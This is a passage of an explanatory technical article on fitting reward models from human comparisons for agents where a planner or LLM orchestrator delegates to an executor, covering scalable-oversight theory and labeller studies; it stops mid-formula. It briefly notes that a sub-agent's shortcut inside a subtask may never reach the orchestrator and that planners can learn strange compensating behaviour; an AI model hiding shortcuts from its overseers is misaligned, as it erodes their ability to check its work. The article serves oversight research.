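# Reward modelling from human feedback for agents that plan at one level and act at another

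## How a two-level agent works and how preferences become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Training then shifts the agent's policy, the rule that chooses its next action based on its current situation, towards behaviour that scored well. This is slow on long tasks, because a reward that arrives only at the end gives little guidance about the hundreds of actions before it. A common remedy is to split the policy in two. A planner issues subgoals, which are targets or instructions, and a separately trained executor takes the actions that should achieve them.

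Someone still has to supply the reward. *PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method for training two-level robot agents, notes that workable rewards are notoriously hard to construct and typically require domain knowledge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the hand-written reward with people's judgements. People pick the better of two behaviours many times, and a reward model, a function fitted to those choices, then scores behaviours. This is harder with a planner, because it acts only through an executor. A person who approves of a result is judging the plan and the executor at once, and someone shown only the plan can't yet see how the executor will carry it out.

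Here, "hierarchical" describes the agent, whereas *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a ranking of feedback signals by importance.

### A robot with subgoals, an orchestrator with sub-agents

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a target location, in some tasks by pushing a block aside or using one as a bridge. At regular intervals, the planner issues a subgoal, which is a desired change in the position and orientation of the robot's body and limbs. At every time step, the executor picks a movement based on the current state and the subgoal. Neither level's reward uses human judgments. The executor's reward is the negative distance between the pose the subgoal specifies and the pose the robot has reached.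 The planner's reward comes from the environment and grows as the robot approaches the target.

In the language-model version, instructions replace positions. An orchestrator, which is a language model, breaks a task into pieces and hands each piece to a sub-agent, a separate model session with its own tools. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) defines a hand-over as a subgoal, a selected working context, a set of tools and a budget. The sub-agent works until it submits a result, and the orchestrator then delegates again or gives its final answer. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, mainstream tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support this arrangement.

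A system can support delegation without its model having been trained to delegate well. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found only one public industrial system in its pool, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose developer explicitly discloses reinforcement learning of the orchestrator. The developer's report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a frozen executor, meaning that the sub-agents run from fixed checkpoints and training updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents' outputs are treated as observations of the environment. The orchestrator's reward, which has no term for a person's opinion of the plan, is a score for the task's outcome plus two bonuses that fade to zero during training. One bonus rewards creating sub-agents, because the orchestrator otherwise tends to end up doing everything itself. The other rewards finished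 subtasks, which discourages the orchestrator from creating sub-agents that serve no purpose.

*E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the work the same way, between a trained orchestrator and frozen executors. The system beat the strongest baselines by 0.7 to 3.8 points across seven benchmarks. Its training signal was also automatic, based on whether the final answer was correct, what the run cost, and whether the plan was well formed and could run.

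The same notation covers both cases.

| Symbol | Meaning | Robot | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_t$ | state at time step $t$ | pose and surroundings | the task, past delegations and returned results |
| $g^*$ | final goal | target location | the user's request |
| $g_t$ | subgoal | desired pose | delegated subtask |
| $a_t$ | action | joint movement | tool call or submitted result |
| $k$ | time steps between planner decisions | fixed in advance | as long as the sub-agents take |
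| $\pi^H, \pi^L$ | planner, executor | two neural networks | orchestrator, sub-agents |

The planner draws a subgoal from $\pi^H(g \mid s, g^*)$, and the executor draws actions from $\pi^L(a \mid s, g)$ until the next planner decision. If the planner decides every $k$ time steps, a task of $L$ time steps contains $T = L/k$ planner decisions.

Executor rewards for robots come in a few variants. Singh and colleagues give the executor −1 for each time step it is further than a small distance $\varepsilon$ from the subgoal, and 0 otherwise. DIPPER, the method in *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), gives 1 inside that distance and 0 outside. Both rewards depend only on the subgoal, not on the final goal $g^*$.

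That separation goes back to 1992, when Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built a hierarchy of managers and sub-managers. Under a principle they named reward hiding, a sub-manager is rewarded if and only if it reaches its assigned target, whether or not the manager's own goal is met. Low levels can therefore become competent before the top level has ever succeeded. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, with path length as the feedback, the hierarchy at first learned more slowly than an ordinary single-level learner and then overtook it, though Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune the learning parameters. In an early form of credit assignment, they also let a higher level learn from a move only when the levels below had done as instructed, which kept the results of disobedience out of the manager's estimates.

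### One decision, many time steps

The executor's problem is a standard Markov decision process. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and every action takes one time step. The planner's decisions do not fit this model because the executor takes many actions between one subgoal and the next, rewards accumulate along the way, and the number of time steps may differ between subgoals.

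Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave the general treatment in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Their basic unit is the option, which consists of a policy, a set of states in which the option may start, and a rule giving the probability that it stops in each state. In their example of opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option may start only where there is a door, and it stops once the door is open. An executor that accepts subgoals amounts to a large family of options, one per subgoal. *HiPER* (2026) applies the same framework to language-model agents, treating each subgoal as an option that stays in force until the next decision boundary.

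Take any Markov decision process and any set of options on it. Sutton and colleagues prove that a planner which chooses only among those options, and runs each to its end, faces a semi-Markov decision process. This is a decision problem in which each choice in each state has an expected reward and a joint probability distribution over where the agent ends up and how long it takes to get there. Standard learning rules carry over with one change. Let $Q(s,g)$ be the estimated long-run value of issuing subgoal $g$ in state $s$. When the executor stops in state $s'$ after $k$ steps, having collected discounted reward $r$, the planner updates

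$$Q(s,g) \leftarrow Q(s,g) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma^{k}\max_{g'}Q(s',g') - Q(s,g)\,\right],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the update and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The change is the exponent $k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a subgoal that takes 5 steps multiplies the value of everything after it by 0.59, and one that takes 20 steps multiplies it by 0.12. A slow executor thus makes a subgoal worth less even when it always succeeds.

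If $k$ is constant, the discount is the same for every subgoal, and the planner's problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process in which each step covers $k$ time steps. Robotics methods commonly use this by summing the rewards over the $k$ steps and storing the total as a single transition. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) returns to the ordinary case in another way, by defining the high-level reward for each single time step as a function of the previous option, the current state and the current option.

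All of this assumes that the options stay fixed. If the executor is still learning, the result of choosing the same subgoal changes over time, a problem known as non-stationarity. It also assumes that the planner's state holds enough information. Dayan and Hinton worried that it might not, because what happens next depends on details that a coarse high-level state leaves out, and they thought this could make the high-level problem insoluble. Orchestrators appear vulnerable to the same problem. In the arrangement that *MS-Eval* describes, each sub-agent works in an isolated context and returns only its results, so a shortcut taken inside a subtask may never reach the orchestrator's state.

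### What a plan is worth

Write $p$ for a plan, $\tau$ for its outcome (everything that happens when the executor carries it out) and $R(\tau)$ for the score of that outcome. The value of the plan from starting state $s_0$ is the expected score:

$$V(p;\pi^L) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\tau \mid s_0,\,p,\,\pi^L)}\big[R(\tau)\big].$$

The executor $\pi^L$ appears on both sides. A plan has no value on its own, only a value under a particular executor.

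Suppose a robot can reach its target by pushing a block aside, which would score 10, or by walking the long way round, which would score 6, and that failure scores nothing. If the executor succeeds at the push 30% of the time and the walk 90% of the time, the plans have expected values of 3 and 5.4. If training then raises the push's success rate to 80%, the values become 8 and 5.4, so the ranking flips even though the plans themselves haven't changed. A judge who assumed perfect execution would have preferred the push from the start.

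Sutton and colleagues give a cleaner example of how the best a planner can do depends on what its executor can do. In their grid of four rooms, each option walks the agent to a doorway. When the goal was in a doorway, two sweeps of planning over these options found the best available policy, while two sweeps over single moves spread accurate values only two cells from the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning over the doorway options alone could never solve the task, because none of them ends there. Their guarantee that a plan achieves its calculated value holds only if the model of each option, meaning the prediction of where it ends and the reward it collects, is correct.

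In the DIPPER paper, Singh and colleagues make the planner's objective depend on the executor by writing it as $J_H(\pi^H, \pi^L_*(\pi^H))$. Here $\pi^L_*(\pi^H)$ is the best possible executor for the subgoals that the planner issues, and the probabilities of reaching each next state depend on it. During training, only the current executor is available, and how far it falls short of the best one changes as training goes on.

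Freezing the executor, as the Kimi developers do, makes $V$ a fixed function of the plan, but $V$ is still hard to estimate. *Kimi K2.5* notes that a final answer can be correct even if some sub-agents failed, and wrong even if some worked correctly. Liu and colleagues try to reduce this noise by going back to a decision, trying alternatives from the same history and running each branch to its end, so that the estimate for that decision draws on several outcomes.

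Freezing the executor also doesn't settle which executor the value refers to. The Kimi developers first train the orchestrator with small sub-agents, for efficiency, and then switch to larger ones, which changes $\pi^L$ partway through training. This may not be a serious problem, since Liu and colleagues report that their orchestrator's learned policy carried over to sets of executors that appeared only at test time. But they scored task performance automatically, so their results don't show whether people's preferences among plans would also carry over.

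### From comparisons to a reward model

The formula for $V$ requires a known score $R$. When no one can write $R$ down, it has to come from comparisons. A judge looks at two stretches of behaviour and records a preference label $y$: $(1,0)$ if the first is better, $(0,1)$ if the second is, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for no preference. The stretches are sequences of states and actions for an ordinary agent, but for a planner they are sequences of states and subgoals, $\sigma = ((s_0,g_0),(s_k,g_k),\ldots)$, with one entry per planner decision.

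To get from labels to scores, researchers assume a link between the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $\hat r_\phi(s,g)$ be a neural network with parameters $\phi$ that scores one subgoal in one state, and let $\hat R_\phi(\sigma)$ be the sum of its scores over a sequence. The model gives the probability that a judge prefers the first sequence as

$$P_\phi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \hat R_\phi(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R_\phi(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R_\phi(\sigma^2)}.$$

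Equal totals give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the reward model means choosing $\phi$ so that these probabilities match the labels, which training does by minimising the cross-entropy loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \Big( y_1 \log P_\phi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + y_2 \log P_\phi[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big).$$

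If the reward model gives the first sequence a total reward 1 higher than the second's and the judge prefers the first, that pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the judge prefers the second, the pair adds 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the totals and, if necessary, reverses their order. Once the reward model fits the labels well enough, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the reward model's scores.

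The formula uses only the difference between the two sequences' total scores. When both sequences contain the same number of decisions, adding the same constant to every subgoal's score does not change that difference, so comparisons of equal length cannot determine the constant. The constant does matter for an orchestrator that chooses how many times to delegate. A positive constant rewards every extra delegation and a negative one penalizes it, regardless of what the judges thought of the plans.

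In deep reinforcement learning, this method comes from the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues, who, according to Singh and colleagues, used human preferences to train a neural-network reward model. Singh and colleagues add that methods of this kind have performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward. In *PIPER*, they apply the method to the planner without human labels. They considered it impractical to collect enough human comparisons of subgoal sequences, so they label each pair automatically, according to which sequence earned more of the environment's own reward for reaching the final goal. The loss does not depend on where the labels come from. An experiment of this kind can show that the fitting works, but not that people would have given the same labels.

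The value of a plan depends on the executor that carries it out, but the fitted score $\hat r_\phi(s,g)$ does not take the executor as an input. If the judge compared outcomes, the score includes the success rate of whichever executor produced them. If the judge compared only the subgoals, the score includes the judge's guess about how well the executor would do.

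## What the person is asked to judge

To compare two plans, a person needs some idea of how the executor will carry them out. The person can imagine perfect execution, allow for the current executor's weaknesses, or watch a recording of each plan being tried. Someone with fixed values can give opposite preference labels depending on which of these they are asked to do.

### Two plans and three answers

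Suppose success is worth 10 for plan A and 7 for plan B, and failure is worth 0 for either. The current executor succeeds at A 40% of the time and at B 90% of the time. The judge knows these values and success rates, and chooses between the plans as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

In idealized-execution feedback, the judge considers how good each plan would be if executed perfectly, so they compare A's 10 with B's 7 and prefer A with probability 0.95. In current-execution feedback, the judge considers how good each plan is with the present executor, so they compare A's 4 with B's 6.3 and prefer A with probability 0.09.

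The other option is to run each plan once and ask which run was better. There are four possible cases:

| A's run | B's run | Chance of this case | Probability that the judge prefers A's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| succeeds | fails | 0.04 | almost 1 |
| fails | succeeds | 0.54 | almost 0 |
| fails | fails | 0.06 | 0.50 |

Weighted by their chances, these give A a probability of about 0.41 of being preferred. Comparisons of runs therefore still favour B, but only weakly. A reward model that applied these labels to the plans would put B ahead by about 0.35 points, whereas the true gap in expected value is 2.3.

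The weaker signal can also favour the wrong plan. If A's success rate rises to 60%, B still has the higher expected value, 6.3 against 6.0, yet A wins about 59% of run comparisons. This happens because a comparison records which run was better but little about the size of the difference. A's lead of 3 when both plans succeed produces nearly as consistent a label as B's lead of 7 when only B succeeds. For any success rate of A between about 50% and 63%, most labels favour the plan with the lower expected value, and collecting more of them only reinforces the wrong ranking in the reward model.

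The mistake is attaching the label to the plan. A reward model that scores what happened in each run can use the same labels to learn that the outcomes are worth 10, 7 and 0, up to a shared constant. Averaging those scores over many runs of each plan then ranks the plans correctly.

Idealized-execution labels lack different information. They show that A's success is worth 3 more than B's, but that isn't enough to rank the plans, even when both success rates have been measured. If the successes were worth 5 and 2, the labels would look the same, but at success rates of 40% and 90%, A would be the better plan, by 2.0 to 1.8. The judge would also have to compare a success with a failure before anyone could use the measured rates to rank the plans.

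### When the whole run is too long to judge

The distinction between idealized and current execution comes from Yan and Lipton's *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2024), a theory paper with no experiments or human subjects. It addresses scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check in full. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already listed hierarchical reinforcement learning as one possible approach and suggested that a person might supply the rewards directly if learning needed little enough data.

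In Yan and Lipton's simple model, the planner makes $H_h$ decisions and the executor takes $H_l$ steps after each one, so a complete run has $H_hH_l$ steps. A person can reliably judge a sequence no longer than the larger of $H_h$ and $H_l$. With 20 planner decisions and 50 steps for each, the run has 1,000 steps and the person can judge 50. They can therefore judge the plan, or the executor's work on one subgoal, but not the whole run. Yan and Lipton use the example of an argumentative essay, in which the planner chooses the arguments and the executor writes each one out. A marker who can't reliably rate the whole essay can still rate its outline and its individual arguments.

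In the formal version, a subgoal is an exact state that the executor should be in after $H_l$ steps. Each step also earns a reward between 0 and 1. The executor therefore has to collect reward along the way, which in the essay means writing clear and persuasive prose, and finish in the subgoal state.

These jobs can conflict. An executor might collect plenty of reward and finish in a state from which the rest of the plan is worthless, and it has no way of calculating that later loss. Yan and Lipton deal with this by adding a bonus for reaching the subgoal. If the planner issued subgoal $a$ in state $s$, and $g(s,a)$ is the state that the subgoal specifies, the executor's reward for action $a'$ in state $s'$ is

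$$r_l(s',a') = r(s',a') + \kappa\,\mathbf{1}[\text{final step and } s'=g(s,a)].$$

They set $\kappa$ to at least $2H_hH_l$, twice the maximum reward for the entire run. In the example, that minimum is 2,000, while the 50 steps can earn a reward of at most 50. The executor would therefore give up all 50 to raise its chance of reaching the subgoal by 2.5 percentage points.

The bonus also makes the planner's problem more stable, because each subgoal has a predictable result when the executor nearly always reaches it. The algorithm for numerical scores therefore plans as if the executor always reaches its subgoal, instead of estimating where the current executor tends to finish.

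### Why scores are enough and comparisons are not

Suppose first that the person can give numerical scores. They watch the executor work on one subgoal and score the steps, and the total score becomes the planner's reward for issuing that subgoal. The algorithm, Hier-UCB-VI, keeps an optimistic estimate of each subgoal's reward. It takes the average score so far, adds an allowance for uncertainty and subtracts a penalty for failing to reach the subgoal. The planner favours subgoals with the highest estimates, so it returns to ones that have scored well and tries ones it has little data on.

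Yan and Lipton prove that this needs no separate judgement of the plan. They measure regret, the total value lost during learning compared with always using the best planner and executor that reach their subgoals. The whole system's regret is at most the sum of the regrets on the individual subgoals, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of visits, so errors at the lower level add up rather than multiply. With a standard learning algorithm for each subgoal, total regret over $K$ runs grows roughly as $\sqrt K$, and the average loss per run shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$.

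This guarantee does not hold for comparisons. The paper's Proposition 1 states that for any deterministic learning rule that uses only low-level comparisons, there is a task on which the rule's loss stays constant however many labels it gets. The proof needs only one planner decision, between two subgoals with two executor steps each. Every run earns a fixed reward, $c_1$ for the first subgoal or $c_2$ for the second, plus any reward that differs from run to run.

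When the judge compares two runs towards the same subgoal, the fixed amount cancels, like the shared constant in section 1. Suppose $c_1=0$ and $c_2=C$ in one world, and the values are swapped in another. The judge's labels have the same probabilities in both worlds, so collecting more labels of this kind would not help distinguish them. A rule that picks the first subgoal given those labels will do so in both worlds and lose $C$ in one of them.

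Comparing drafts of one argument in the essay shows which draft is better, but not whether a different argument would have served the essay better, so someone also has to compare across subgoals. With numerical scores, that comparison is automatic because all the scores are on a common scale.

Low-level comparisons are enough, however, when they cover all the features on which plans differ, and Yan and Lipton advise against collecting any plan comparisons in that case. For example, suppose the value of any argument depends on its evidence and clarity, and drafts of a single argument vary in both. Comparing the drafts shows how much each quality matters, and the same weights can be used to rank different arguments.

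### The executor in the judge's head

Where plan comparisons are necessary, Yan and Lipton assume that the reward for an action is a weighted sum of known features,

$$r(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta^*\rangle,$$

where $\phi$ lists the features and $\theta^*$ holds the unknown weights. The judge compares totals under the Bradley-Terry model. But a plan's features, like its value, depend on the executor, so the judge has to have one in mind.

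In current-execution feedback, the person judges a plan as the existing executor would carry it out. This matches the behaviour the planner will produce, but the judge has to know how well the executor handles each subgoal, and that knowledge goes out of date as the executor improves. In idealized-execution feedback, the person assumes a perfect executor. For example, they judge how good a program would be if every helper function worked, or an essay if every argument were written perfectly. This takes less effort, and the standard stays fixed.

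This biases the reward model, because it is trained on the features that the real executor produces, while the judge responded to the features of perfect execution. Plan A leads plan B by 3 points under perfect execution but trails by 2.3 with the present executor, a mismatch of 5.3 points. If training raised the executor's success rates to 90% for A and 100% for B, A would lead by 2 points with the real executor, and the mismatch would fall to 1.

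Yan and Lipton bound this mismatch in terms of $N_l$, the number of low-level comparisons used to train the executor, and $N_h$, the number of plan comparisons. The squared mismatch summed over all the plan comparisons is of order $N_h/N_l$, or about $1/N_l$ for each. The mismatch for each plan comparison shrinks with more low-level comparisons, which improve the executor, but not with more plan comparisons, because each new one has the same bias.

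The Hier-REGIME algorithm first collects the low-level comparisons, fits the weights and computes the executor. It then keeps the executor fixed while it collects plan comparisons and chooses the planner. At both stages it selects pairs whose features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have covered poorly.

### What 10,000 labels buy

Corollary 1 of the paper bounds the gap in value between the best planner and executor that reach their subgoals and the pair that the algorithm learns. Ignoring constants, the bounds are:

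| Feedback | Bound on the gap | Contribution of 10,000 low-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Idealized execution, with both levels needed | $N_l^{-1/4}+N_h^{-1/2}$ | 0.1 |
| Current execution, with both levels needed | $N_l^{-1/2}+N_h^{-1/2}$ | 0.01 |
| Low-level comparisons only, where they are enough | $N_l^{-1/2}$ | 0.01 |

Reducing the term from 0.1 to 0.01 at the slower rate would take 100 million low-level labels. Halving it takes 16 times as many labels at the slower rate and 4 times as many at the faster one. The two bounds that need labels at both levels are 0.11 and 0.02 with 10,000 plan labels, but 0.2 and 0.11 with only 100, so current-execution feedback loses much of its advantage.

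These figures show how the bounds scale, not how many labels a real project would need. For idealized-execution feedback, the required number of low-level labels grows with the fourth power of the sum of the number of features and a multiple of the number of planner decisions. Doubling both numbers multiplies the requirement by 16. The bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the reward weights, which include the bonus $\kappa$. With two planner decisions and two steps for each, $\kappa$ is at least 8, and this factor is already about 9 million if the feature differences have a maximum length of 1.

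The slower rate may also be due more to the proof than to the feedback. The bound on the squared error in the fitted weights contains a noise term of order $1/N_h$, a bias term of order $1/N_l$, and a cross term of order $1/\sqrt{N_l}$. The cross term dominates when there are many plan labels, and its square root gives $N_l^{-1/4}$. But the cross term is twice the product of a noise part and a bias part, so the same proof could use $2ab \le a^2+b^2$ to bound it by the other two terms. The rate would then be $N_l^{-1/2}+N_h^{-1/2}$, the same as for current-execution feedback.

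If that correction holds, the kinds of feedback differ only in the constants. Even without the correction, the corollary compares two upper bounds, and the paper gives no lower bound showing that learning from idealized-execution feedback must be slower. Plans A and B show that the bias is real, but it is unclear how quickly it fades as the executor improves.

### If a subgoal can't be reached

The bias fades only under Yan and Lipton's assumption that every subgoal is reachable, meaning that some executor policy is certain to reach it in the time allowed. Plan A's 40% success rate would then improve with training. If 40% is instead the best any executor can do, perhaps because the robot's gripper is too weak, idealized-execution labels keep favouring A however long training lasts, and each choice of A over B loses 2.3 points.

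Yan and Lipton defend the assumption by pointing to tasks that people already know how to divide, such as essays with outlines and mazes made of rooms. The assumption seems reasonable for essays but is riskier when a language model invents the subgoals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the model may propose subgoals that are plausible but physically infeasible, and recommends checking each one against hard physical constraints before execution.

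Subgoals that the executor fails to reach are also a familiar problem in ordinary hierarchical training. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025), which trains from task returns instead of human preferences, describes planners that waste decisions by repeatedly choosing ineffective subgoals. Its method gives the planner positive returns only when the executor reaches the assigned subgoal, and uses records of failed attempts to identify unreliable subgoals. Idealized-execution feedback has no such check, because the judge assumes that the executor reaches every subgoal.

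Even with reachable subgoals, the guarantee covers only the best plan that the available subgoals allow. Yan and Lipton acknowledge this and offer a partial answer for numerical scores. The learner tries several candidate sets of subgoals and aims to do about as well as the best of them, though all of the sets may be poor.

### What the reward and the instructions must do

The linear reward is also a strong assumption. The value of one argument can still depend on another, because the state includes the essay so far and a feature can describe how well a new argument follows from it. But someone has to supply that feature before learning begins. The algorithm also needs a simulator of the environment accurate enough to predict the features that each candidate policy would produce. A neural reward model like the one in *PIPER* learns its own features from the labels, so these error rates do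 not apply directly to it.

Yan and Lipton make a less visible assumption, that instructions can make the judge value reaching the subgoal above any threshold they choose. With numerical scores, the algorithm adds a bonus $\kappa$ to the executor's reward for reaching the subgoal, but with comparisons, the judge has to give that outcome the extra weight. In the example with 20 decisions of 50 steps, the judge would virtually always have to prefer a run that reached the subgoal and did everything else badly to an excellent run that just missed it. This is a demanding instruction, though people may be able to follow it.

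### Whether a judge can know the executor

To give current-execution feedback, the judge must know how the executor performs. Yan and Lipton leave open how the judge would learn this, but suggest that AI assistance might supply the information. A simpler start would be to show the judge measured success rates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* already recommends testing low-level skills independently, because a planner above an unreliable executor can learn strange behaviour to compensate.

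Taking part in an agent's work may not be enough to learn when to trust it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports a user study of people working with language-model agents on everyday tasks. Their involvement helped correct imperfect plans and wrong actions, but it did not significantly improve calibrated trust (trust that matches the agent's reliability) in either the plans or their execution. The initial plans all had a clear, logical structure, which may have given users little reason to doubt them. The study did not collect preference labels for training, so it is only indirect evidence of what a labeller would know.

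A mistaken belief about the executor changes the labels just as a real change in the executor would. Suppose the judge of plans A and B thinks A succeeds 70% of the time. The judge then values A at 7 and B at 6.3, and prefers A with probability 0.67, although the true values are 4 and 6.3. More labels from that judge would repeat the error.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what the judge believes the AI is doing and interpreting the feedback accordingly. In the example, a designer who knew that the judge had assumed 70% could fit the labels using that figure, learn what the outcomes are worth, and then value the plans using the measured 40%. Idealized-execution feedback would be a convenient special case, because the question lets the designer assume 100%. The method requires a correct model of the judge's beliefs. The paper supports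 the method with theory and conceptual examples, but does not test it with labellers.

### Whether people answer the question put to them

The closest human evidence comes from agents without a separate planner and executor. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, asked whether people judge a stretch of behaviour by the rewards collected in it or by the quality of the decisions. They measure the first by partial return, the sum of rewards within the stretch, which is what the Bradley-Terry formula in section 1 uses. They measure the second by regret, here the value lost by each action compared with the best action available:

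$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

$V^*$ is the value of acting optimally from a state, and $Q^*$ is the value of taking a particular action and acting optimally afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return but still has positive regret. Another example compares a car about to hit a wall with one that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Partial return favours the first car because the recording stops before it hits the wall.

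In a grid-world driving task, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's labels better than partial return did, and that reward models fitted on the assumption that labels reflect regret led to better policies. But the task had no randomness, so it couldn't show whether people would still favour a good decision that turned out badly.

A person who judges a planner's decision, setting aside luck in the outcome, still has to choose which executor to assume. Choosing B has a regret of 3 if execution is perfect, while choosing A has a regret of 2.3 with the present executor.

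*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether a labelling procedure could steer people towards one kind of judgement. All subjects first learned the rules and rewards of the driving task. In one experiment, some subjects saw each path's partial return beside it and others saw its regret, with roughly 40 people in each group after exclusions. Both displays moved labels significantly towards the quantity shown. Training people to calculate either quantity also worked, with 10 people in each group, but regret training did not significantly shift labels when subjects moved to a different task.

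Changing only the question had a weaker effect. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced a shift towards regret that was too small to be significant. Each group had only nine people after the researchers removed the data of 33 of the 60 subjects, mostly because of failed comprehension and attention checks. Even so, reward models trained on the labels from either reworded question produced near-optimal behaviour more often than those trained on the control group's labels.

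Another experiment added chance, which makes it the closest to plans A and B. Entering a tunnel sent the vehicle to a random tunnel exit, so a sensible choice could end badly, or the reverse. With 10 people in each group, the question about decision-making again had no significant effect. The researchers meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly moved labels towards regret instead.

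These results give some reason to doubt whether a single sentence on the labelling screen will reliably separate idealized-execution from current-execution feedback. They also suggest that the 59% majority for plan A could be too pessimistic, because that figure is based on a judge who looks only at how each run turned out. In the driving task without chance, even the control group's labels depended on more than the rewards already collected. A judge who discounted luck might prefer B after watching both plans succeed, but only if they knew that A is usually less likely to succeed. The subjects had learned how the tunnels worked before judging, whereas a labeller would have to learn the executor's success rate for each subgoal.

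People may find idealized-execution questions easier. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers limited evidence on how people judge plans under that assumption. Participants judged plans written in a formal planning language, which specifies what each action requires and does, so they didn't have to consider whether an executor might fail. Explanations from the language model made their evaluations more accurate but had little effect on their trust. Letting the planner refine its plan showed some potential to raise trust but didn't significantly improve accuracy. A labeller's confidence in a plan is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether their judgement was right.

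Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of labels for outcomes and decisions. The outcome labels would show that winning the lottery is better than losing, while the decision labels would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. For a planner, each set would also need to record which executor the judge saw or had in mind.

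## Fitting a reward model to comparisons of subgoal sequences

Singh and colleagues compute PIPER's preference labels from the environment's reward instead of asking people. That reward is sparse, showing only whether the robot is at its final goal. *Hierarchical learning from human preferences and curiosity* (Bougie and Ichise, 2021) and *MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) both used labels collected from people, so their results are more informative about training a planner on human judgements.

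### One round of training

In PIPER, the planner and the executor each learn from a store of past experience. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts. For each planner decision, the program stores the state, the final goal, the subgoal, the reward and the state in which the executor finished.
2. The program draws two sequences of states and subgoals from the planner's store and labels one of them as better.
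3. It fits the reward model to the labels, using the cross-entropy loss from section 1.
4. It draws a batch of stored planner decisions and replaces their old rewards with the reward model's scores.
5. It updates the planner on the rescored batch and the executor on its own subgoal reward. Both updates use soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that also encourages varied choices.

To label a pair, the program scores each planner decision 0 if the executor finished close to the final goal and −1 if it didn't. It then labels the sequence with the higher total as preferred. For example, a sequence of eight decisions scores −4 if the robot is close to the goal after only the last four, and −8 if it never gets there.

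The program already has these totals, so it could train the planner on them directly. But a fitted reward model can spread credit across the subgoals in a sequence. It is trained to score the whole winning sequence higher than the losing one, so a subgoal that often appears in winning sequences can score well even if the robot was still far from the goal when it reached that subgoal.

The labels also lose information, because the program had the exact totals but the labels record only which was higher. Most labels can therefore favour a route that is worse on average, as run comparisons could with plan A in section 2.

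### Learning from runs that all fail

Early in training, almost no sequence reaches the goal. Two failed sequences of eight decisions both score −8, so we can't use their scores to tell which subgoals were better.

PIPER handles this with hindsight relabelling, which treats a place the robot reached as if it had been the goal. Suppose the robot was in the north-west room of a maze at the end of one decision in the first sequence, but never went there in the second. With that spot as the goal, the totals become −7 and −8, and the label favours the first sequence. The robot has learned something about getting to that room, which may help when a real goal lies in that direction. One pair can yield several labels, each for a different substitute goal.

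The reward model then needs the goal behind each label as an input. Otherwise, the same pair of sequences would get opposite labels depending on whether the goal was a spot from the first sequence or the second. The paper's notation for the fitted reward, $\hat r_\phi(s,g)$, omits the final goal, but the planner receives that goal as input, and the reward model presumably does too.

New labels keep changing the reward model, which makes the planner's target unstable. PIPER therefore rescores experience with a second copy of the reward model, whose parameters $\phi'$ follow the first copy's at a rate $\rho$:

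$$\phi' \leftarrow \rho\,\phi + (1-\rho)\,\phi'.$$

A small $\rho$ makes the second copy change slowly. The paper's settings list an averaging coefficient of 0.8, which in this formula would move the copy 80% of the way at every step. Some software applies the coefficient to the old copy instead, in which case the copy would move 20% of the way. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check which convention the code uses.

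### Favouring subgoals within reach

A planner that maximises this reward may issue subgoals that the executor can't reach. Singh and colleagues therefore add a term based on the executor's value function $V^L(s,g)$, which estimates the total reward the executor will collect while pursuing subgoal $g$ from state $s$. The executor gets −1 for every time step it is not at its subgoal, so the value is about −5 for a subgoal it reaches in 5 steps and much lower for one it never reaches.

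They derive the term by penalising the planner for straying from a reference policy that favours subgoals with high executor value. The reference policy chooses $g$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda V^L(s,g)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is written out, the planner's reward for a decision becomes

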